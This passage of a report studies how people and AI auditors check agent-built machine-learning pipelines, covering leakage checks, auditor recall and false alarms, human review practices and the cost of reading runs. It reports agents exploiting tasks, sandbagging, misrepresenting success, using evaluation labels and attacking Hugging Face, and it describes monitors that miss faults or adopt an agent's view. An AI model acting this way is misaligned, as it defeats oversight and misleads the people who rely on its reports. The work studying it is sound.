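Even an exact test can enforce a debatable rule. GRACE-DS treats refitting on the combined training and validation records as a critical error, although a user may want to do that once the search is over. A person has to decide whether the refit is acceptable for the project, even though a program can detect it reliably.

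### Sound decisions with worse scores

Du and colleagues also estimate how much a decision mattered. Their tool replaces the agent's choice *a* with an alternative *a′*, reruns the stages that depend on it, and computes

Δ = metric(*a′*) − metric(*a*)

Across 45 alternatives, Δ ranged from −4.9% to +8.3%, with an average magnitude of 1.6%. Changing the type of model had the largest effect and changing the data preparation the smallest. This order held in all 500 repetitions with simulated noise, but the average effects in those repetitions were larger, between 2.4% and 3.6%.

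A large Δ shows that a decision affected the metric, not whether the decision was right. In LeakBench, dropping the leaking columns was correct, but it halved the area under the precision–recall curve on the Chinese records. On those records, this method would rate the leaking model as the better choice. A reviewer should therefore decide whether a choice is legitimate before looking at Δ.

A monitor can also mistake an honest failure for an exploit, because an agent that tries a reasonable method and gets an odd result can leave a record that looks suspicious. *Hacking or Just Failing?* therefore counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes. A single false-alarm rate, measured mostly on successful runs, could hide the false alarms on failures. The paper also finds that a more capable monitor is better at telling exploits from failures.

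### AI auditors of agent logs

The most detailed tests of language models as auditors come from general software and research tasks. METR (2025) assembled MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, to test such auditors. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts by hand. In 103 transcripts, an agent had exploited a task without being prompted to. In another 1,505, METR had instructed the agent to sandbag (perform worse than it could or sabotage the task). A further 1,014 were harmless. When the cut-off was set to flag 5% of harmless transcripts, METR's best auditors caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones.

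Access to the agent's private reasoning helped the auditors detect sandbagging but made little difference in detecting exploitation. METR suspects this is because an exploit has to appear in the agent's output, such as its code. This is encouraging for pipelines, where the user may have the code but not the reasoning.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with two of METR's original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept METR's prompt almost unchanged. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused the task. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the exploitation and about 80% of the sandbagging.

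OpenTools' news summary of what appears to be this study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the exploitation and that there were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

An auditor can have high recall and still raise many false alarms, for the same reason as in the base-rate example. If about 3% of runs were exploitative, an auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would be wrong in three fifths of its alarms. The real share may be lower. In Transluce's analysis of 8,600 real coding sessions (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*), around 2% were severe cases of misrepresented success. An auditor with the same error rates would catch about 169 of these roughly 172 cases but also raise about 421 false alarms.

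Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors are unsuitable where a user must catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. Such an estimate has to correct for false alarms. If a share *a* of all runs raises an alarm, the recall is *r* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, then the share of bad runs is

π = (*a* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

If automated review raises alarms on 6.9% of runs, with 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, about 2% of runs are bad. If the false-alarm rate is really 4%, about 3% are bad. When bad behaviour is rare, even estimating how common it is requires a precise measurement of the false-alarm rate.

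### Planted and natural faults

Planted faults make it possible to test auditors against known answers, but they can be unrealistically easy to detect. OpenTools reports that the auditors detected 71% to 81% of the sandbagging, all of it synthetic. METR created these cases by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and having another model remove mentions of the instructions from its reasoning. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that agents might be able to use subtler strategies. The detection rates could be much lower for an agent that underperforms without instructions.

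MALT's cases of exploitation are natural, but they aren't a random sample. METR found them through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification, then confirmed them by hand. An exploit with a plausible score and ordinary wording was less likely to be included. The 98% recall therefore applies to exploits that METR had already found, of which there are at most 103.

Planted faults aren't always easy to find. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 32.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37.1% at identifying planted sabotage, with half credit for partial answers.

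It's better to test a reviewer on both inserted and natural faults, as *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) does. Its detector mostly catches answers that match the reference value when that value appears in neither the executed output nor anything the agent read. The researchers inserted the reference value into runs that the detector had cleared. The detector then flagged 36 of 38 runs in which nothing supported the value, and two of 45 in which executed code had written it. The researchers also checked by hand all 63 alarms on two agents' natural runs, and all were correct. This check measures precision under real conditions, but it can't reveal exploits that raised no alarm.

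### Shared blind spots

A second language model may accept the first one's mistakes, since both have learned from similar material. If the agent misses 10% of its own mistakes and an independent reviewer also misses 10%, only 1% get past both, but if both miss the same mistakes, 10% still get through. Du and colleagues intended to reduce this risk by pairing an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a checker built on GPT-4. But their experiments used rules instead of live model calls, so the results don't show whether the pairing helps.

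METR ran into a related problem while investigating how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hall and Thompson report that METR used language models to read the agents' transcripts and found that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" it was reviewing. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company.

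Blind spots can also build up over time. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. As agents write more of a company's code, tests and documentation, reviewers begin to judge new work against that material. An agent's consistent mistakes can then end up in the tests that should catch them. This is a reason not to let an agent that builds a pipeline write its own leakage checks. A checking program written by someone else is unaffected by the agent's confident explanations, though it will miss any fault its author didn't think of.

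### Coverage and cost

Automated review is attractive mainly because it can cover everything. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI has a model review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with results available about 30 minutes later. A user can usually wait that long for a review of a finished pipeline, but during a search, an agent might build ten more attempts on a faulty data split in that time.

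Rule-based checks add almost no running time. The four components of Du and colleagues' tool took 92 milliseconds in total, nearly all of it spent testing the finished model. Du and colleagues estimate that replacing the rules with language-model calls would add 35 to 140 seconds for 70 evaluations, or half a second to two seconds each. That would lengthen a five-minute AIDE run by 12% to 47%, but a one-hour run by only 1% to 4%.

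Reading long transcripts is far more expensive. METR spent roughly $400,000 on language-model calls for the Hugging Face investigation, which involved about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. That is about $300 per transcript, although the money also paid for other analyses. Pipeline logs are usually much shorter, but a user who has a model review every step of every attempt will face the same kind of cost on a smaller scale.

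A user can save money by running a cheap check first and a thorough one only where needed, as the two-stage judge in AgentPressureBench did. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* used an initial check to decide when to run its full audit, and this cut token use by 82% and 86% in two simulated systems. The audit still detected every attack and raised no false alarms on harmless runs. But those runs apparently contained no legitimate use of sensitive operations, which would be the hardest for a cheap check to clear.

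## What people inspect, what it costs, and how much is enough

An automated reviewer flags some runs and leaves many more unflagged, and a person still has to decide which ones to open. Most of the evidence on how people make this choice comes from developers who supervise agents that write ordinary software.

### What experienced developers look at

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers, each lasting about an hour, in July and August 2025. All of the developers used agents for work at least once a week, and 12 used them daily. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers.

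Before the agent wrote any code, the developers set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and drafted a plan with it, often splitting the task into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. They did most of their checking afterwards, by reading the changes, running tests or asking another language model for an opinion.

How closely the developers read the code depended on what it was for. One developer who contributes to a larger production system reads and approves every line. Another is happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design doesn't matter. Between these extremes, the developers relied on four shortcuts. The last column gives an example of a pipeline fault that each shortcut would miss.

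| Shortcut | What it assumes | A fault that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the plan instead of the code | The agent followed the plan | The plan reserves some records for a final check, but the agent tunes on them |
| Relying on passing tests | The tests cover everything that matters | A column recorded after the outcome raises every score |
| Skimming the changes and the summary | Serious faults look odd | One ordinary line of code puts the same patient on both sides of the split |
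| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory | The agent knows the subject better | A library's default setting shuffles records that should stay in date order |

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more output than anyone can read, which seems fair. But relying on tests is riskier for a pipeline than for ordinary software, because a fault in ordinary software tends to make a test fail, while leakage or label use raises the score.

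The developers also said that an agent's code is hard to review because there is a lot of it and they understand it less well than their own. After each correction, they feel they have to review everything again because the agent may have changed other parts. Even reading every line provides limited assurance. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

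### What earns a user's trust

In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) studied software that chooses and tunes predictive models automatically, a forerunner of today's agents. They asked 20 students with machine-learning experience to sort 27 kinds of information by how much each mattered for trusting a model. Evaluation metrics came first on average, while information about how the software had split the data came 24th.

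The same students reviewed screenshots of four loan-approval models and said whether they would deploy any of them. With the standard screens, three of the 20 said they would. With one extra display, either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the software constructed features, 16 said they would. The models were the same in both cases. The extra display helped students understand the process, but it didn't test whether any model would work on new applicants. The study measured trust, not the ability to find faults, and professionals might have answered differently.

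Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, came closer to measuring how people look for faults. They watched 22 professionals make 52 checks of analyses written by an OpenAI tool. In 39 of those checks, the analysis contained an error. The errors were subtle. In one task, the tool listed the top-rated Nivea products but missed those sold under the name "Nivea Men". In another, it mistook a column marking the year 2021 for one holding the hotels' rankings for that year.

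The participants often began by asking what the tool had done and turned to the data once something looked wrong. This order is risky when the explanation is fluent, because a reader who notices nothing wrong in it may never check the data. The participants had seen a deliberate error in a practice task, so they were probably more alert than someone checking an agent's tenth script of the day.

A user can look at the data before reading the agent's explanation. For a pipeline, this could mean counting the records before and after each step, checking how many people appear in both the training and validation sets, and opening a few rows of the table the model learns from. These checks take a few minutes and don't depend on the explanation.

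### What happens when output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how review changes when agents produce more code. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completes. The study analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

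The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares cover the same period as the growth in volume, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11). The number with a written comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. This is consistent with another of their results, that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The amount of detailed review per person seems to have stayed nearly constant, although a reviewer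 can read a change carefully and have nothing to say.

Changes labelled as written by AI also took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The company assigned the labels, and AI-written changes may differ from the others in ways the comparison doesn't account for.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that it is weak evidence about unnoticed defects or how easy the code will be to maintain. A flat reversal rate would be even less reassuring for predictive models, because a team has no obvious reason to reverse a change that raised the score.

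### What expert reading finds

Expert reading takes much longer than approving a code change. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 of language-model use for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference, and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

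A check for cheating would not have revealed these failures. The research team read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its results look better. In five cases a subordinate agent made up or misreported a result, but the main agent caught each one before the final draft. The agents also supplied code to reproduce their results.

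The experts objected to the agents' judgement. One agent had tested its method on traits that looked hand-picked. The other had tried a few signals from inside a model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections, but listed them among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The experts' main contribution was to recognise which objections were fatal.

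Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because experts must spend "days on the review" to grade this thoroughly. At two eight-hour days and $100 an hour, one review would cost $1,600. Each agent used less than $1,500 of its $3,000 allowance, so the review would cost about as much as the language-model calls behind the work. The experts may have graded more harshly because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had answered the same questions in their own way. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

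Another expert might have raised different objections. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, and reports an overlap of only 3.4% between the points raised by two human reviewers. If that is a share of everything either reviewer raised, and every point was equally easy to find, each reviewer raised only about 7% of the possible points. The share is probably higher for serious faults, since reviews also contain matters of taste. But the low overlap suggests that a single review that finds no faults is weak evidence that a piece of work is sound, and that a second reviewer can add a lot.

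### When reading a run is worth the cost

Whether to read a run depends on four quantities:

- *q*, the chance that the run has a serious fault;
- *r*, the chance that the reader finds the fault if there is one;
- *L*, the loss that the user avoids by finding it now;
- *c*, the cost of reading.

Without a reading, the expected loss is *qL*. With a reading, the user pays *c* and still suffers the loss if the reader misses the fault, so the expected total is *c* + *q*(1−*r*)*L*. Reading is cheaper when

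*q* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a reading takes two hours at $100 an hour, 5% of runs are faulty, and the reader finds 60% of the faults. Reading then pays if a fault would cost more than $200 / (0.05 × 0.6), or about $6,700. The time a reader spends on suspicions that turn out to be wrong should also count towards *c*.

The hardest quantity to estimate is *r*, and it varies by fault. An experienced programmer will probably notice a script that copies validation labels, but may have almost no chance of noticing that a hospital fills in a column only after the patient has left. A nurse who knows the hospital's records might spot that column but miss the copied labels. If several faults are possible, the quantity to use is the sum of *q* × *r* × *L* over all of them. The best reader is the person most likely to find the faults that would cause the largest losses, who may not be the best programmer.

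The same rule applies to parts of a run. The code that splits the data, the feature list and the scoring code are usually a small part of a pipeline, but many of the faults described so far would be visible there. If a reviewer can read those parts in 15 minutes and find half as many faults as in the full two hours, the break-even loss falls from about $6,700 to about $1,700.

An automated review can help people choose which runs to read by separating those with a high *q* from those with a low one. At the error rates in the earlier base-rate calculation, about a third of flagged decisions were faulty, compared with one in 180 unflagged decisions. If the same proportions held for whole runs, a two-hour reading of a flagged run would be worth paying for when a fault would cost more than about $1,000. For an unflagged run, the fault would have to cost more than about $60,000.

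### Signs that call for a full reading

Some signs raise the chance of a fault enough to justify a full reading even when the loss is moderate:

- **A perfect or nearly perfect score** on a task where people and published models make mistakes. Most of the exploitative GPT and Claude runs in AgentPressureBench ended this way.
- **A sudden jump.** For two scripts that disagree on 20 of 200 validation records, a gain of 7 points would be more than three standard errors.
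- **A validation score well above the held-out score**, by more than chance would explain.
- **One feature that does nearly all the work**, especially if nobody can explain why it should.
- **A change in the data, the split or the scoring program** at the same time as an improvement.
- **A crash followed by a success** on a data file with no known source.
- **A report that omits the number of attempts**, or claims work that doesn't appear in the log.

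An unusually long run is a weaker sign, because difficult problems also take time. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated long runs as a hint that the agent had lost track of the task.

None of these signs proves a fault. A large jump can come from fixing a real bug, such as one that scrambled the labels. Reading is often quick when the audit trail shows which edit came with the jump, because the reader can start with that edit. If a sign raises the chance of a fault from 5% to 50%, the break-even loss for a two-hour reading falls from about $6,700 to about $670.

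A user can infer less from the absence of warning signs than from their presence. The small language models in LeakBench built models that had data leakage but unremarkable scores, and a search can inflate its best score gradually. A user who reads only suspicious runs therefore won't learn how often the others are faulty.

### Reading a random sample

Someone who supervises many runs can find this out by reading some at random. If a share *q* of runs is faulty and the reader recognises every fault, the chance that *n* randomly chosen runs include at least one faulty run is

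1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

In AgentPressureBench, agents exploited the labels in about 30% of runs. At that rate, someone who read nine runs would have a 96% chance of finding at least one such run. If the rate were only 2%, they would need to read 149 runs for a 95% chance. At two hours per run, reading nine takes 18 hours, while reading 149 takes more than seven working weeks.

These numbers assume that the reader recognises a fault on seeing it. If the reader recognises only some of them, *q* in the formula becomes *q* × *r*, and the sample has to be larger:

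| Share of runs that are faulty | Runs to read for a 95% chance, if the reader recognises every fault | The same, if the reader recognises 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 16 |
| 10% | 29 | 49 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |

The calculation also works in reverse. If a reader checks 60 random runs and finds no faults, the 95% upper limit on the share of faulty runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 5%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of clean readings. If the reader recognises only 60% of faults, the limit rises to about 8%. If the reader can't recognise a fault at all, 60 clean readings provide no evidence about it.

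The runs must also be a fair sample of the ones the user cares about. Sixty clean runs on tables of customer data are weak evidence of how the agent will do on medical images, or after its maker replaces the underlying language model. The 50 scripts from a single search don't count as 50 runs, because if the agent makes a bad data split in the third script, most of the later ones may repeat it. For a single search, reading the final script and the scripts it was built from is more useful than sampling from all 50.

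Reading a sample of an agent's runs helps a user judge how far to trust the agent in general, but it can't establish that a particular model is sound. A user who reads 60 runs and finds no faults still can't rule out a fault rate of up to 5%, so anyone about to rely on one important model should read the run that produced it.

### Which check catches which failure

Reading is the most flexible check but also one of the most expensive, so it makes sense to run cheaper checks first.

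| Check | Selection inflation | Use of evaluation labels | Data leakage | Selective reporting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out set, scored once | Corrects it | Exposes it | Exposes only leaks from preparation, if the user removed the records first | Corrects the score but doesn't show the attempts | Labelled data, a fifth of it in AIRA2 |
| Labels and scoring out of the agent's reach | No | Prevents it | No | Allows a count of the scores given | Set-up, and some extra running time |
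| One-bit feedback | Limits it | Only if the labels are also hidden | No | No | Less information for the agent |
| Rebuilding from a short prompt | Exposes severe cases | Exposes large effects | No | Sometimes exposes a lucky run | One to three training runs |
| Audit trail | Shows the number of attempts | Shows the code, if someone reads it | Lists the columns used | Exposes it, if someone compares it with the report | Storage and reading time |
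| Checking when each column becomes known | No | No | Exposes columns recorded too late | No | Time from someone who knows the data |
| Automated review of the record | Partly | Often | Partly | Partly | From under a second to hundreds of dollars per run, plus false alarms |
| Expert reading | Partly | Usually | Depends on knowledge of the data | Usually, with the full record | Hours to days |
| Fresh outcomes | Corrects it | Exposes it | Exposes most leaks | Shows real performance but not the attempts | Waiting, and any harm in the meantime |

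No single check in the table covers every problem, but a few that take little effort cover most of them together. A held-out set that the agent can't read deals with selection inflation and label use. Checking the data columns catches many of the leaks that a held-out set misses, and an audit trail with a count of attempts exposes selective reporting.

These checks also reduce the value of reading, because fewer faults remain to find. Suppose that 20% of an agent's runs are faulty: 12% through label use or a badly inflated score, 5% through columns recorded too late, and 3% in some other way. A fault costs $5,000, and reading a run costs $200 and finds 60% of faults. With no other checks, reading is worth 0.20 × 0.6 × $5,000, or $600 a run. If a held-out set has already caught the first group, reading is worth $240. If someone has also checked the columns, it is worth $90, less than the $200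 it costs. This optimistically assumes that the checks catch every fault in their group, but imperfect checks can also reduce the value of reading below its cost.

### A prototype and a clinical model

Suppose a small company wants a demonstration of a model that sorts customer emails by topic. Nobody will act on the results, and a faulty model would waste about a day of work, or $800. The user gave the agent all the labelled emails, so the chance of a fault might be as high as 30%. A full reading is then worth 0.3 × 0.6 × $800, or $144, which is less than the $200 it costs. Checking only the data split and the scoring code for ten minutes costs about $17, and is worth $72 if it reveals half of what a full reading would.

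The user should also set aside 200 emails before the run and score the final model on them once. That is enough for a demonstration. If the company later uses the model to route real complaints, the possible loss changes, and the user has to decide again how much checking is enough.

For a model that warns doctors which patients may die, a hospital needs to do much more. It should begin with the checks that don't require reading code:

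1. Keep each patient's records on one side of the split, and hold out whole hospitals if others will use the model.
2. Have someone who knows the records confirm when each column becomes available.
3. Keep the labels and the scoring program out of the agent's reach, and store a complete audit trail.
4. Have people read the final pipeline and the history that led to it.
5. Run the model on new patients without showing its predictions to doctors, and compare them with the outcomes.

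The hospital can also use the rule to decide how many people should read the pipeline in Step 4. Suppose the chance of a serious fault is still 10%, each reader has a 50% chance of finding it, a reading takes a week and costs $6,000, and the hospital estimates the loss from a fault at $1 million. The first reading is worth $50,000. If it finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 5.3%, and a second reading is worth about $26,000. A third is worth about $14,000 and a fourth about $7,000. A fifth would be worth about $3,000, which is less than it costs, so the hospital should stop at four.

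This calculation assumes that the readers miss different things, so two readers with different knowledge will help the hospital more than four similar ones. Putting a price on deaths is also contentious. A hospital that refuses to do so can instead set the highest chance of a fault it will accept and add readings until the chance falls below that limit. With the same numbers, getting below 1% takes four readings that find no fault.

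### When outcomes are enough

In some settings, a user can reasonably judge a model by its results in use without reading the code. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues argued that, in ordinary software, nobody would have to look at the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted. For a predictive model, comparing its predictions with new outcomes comes closest to such a test.

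The argument is strongest when results arrive quickly, because a fault then causes little loss. Suppose an online shop uses a model to recommend products, and a faulty model would lose it $300 a day in sales. If the shop would notice within two days, the loss is $600. With a 5% chance of a fault and a 60% chance that a reader would catch it, a reading is worth $18, well below its cost of $200. If the shop would take 90 days to notice, the loss is $27,000 and a reading is worth $810.

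Speed depends on the number of cases and how soon each result arrives. Suppose 3% of a shop's visitors normally buy something and a faulty model reduces this to 2.7%. To detect the drop four times out of five, the shop would have to show the old recommendations to about 48,000 randomly chosen visitors and the new ones to another 48,000. A large shop can do that in a day. A shop with 1,000 visitors a day would need about three months, so it should read the run first.

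The outcome also has to measure what the user wants. A recommendation model can raise sales this week by promoting products that customers later return. Some outcomes are missing for the cases that matter. A lender sees whether accepted applicants repay, but never learns whether those it refused would have. If the agent keeps releasing new versions until one does well, the live results become another validation set.

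Finally, the user must be able to undo the damage. A shop can restore yesterday's recommendations within minutes. A hospital can switch off a faulty model just as quickly, but that doesn't help a patient whose illness the model has already missed.
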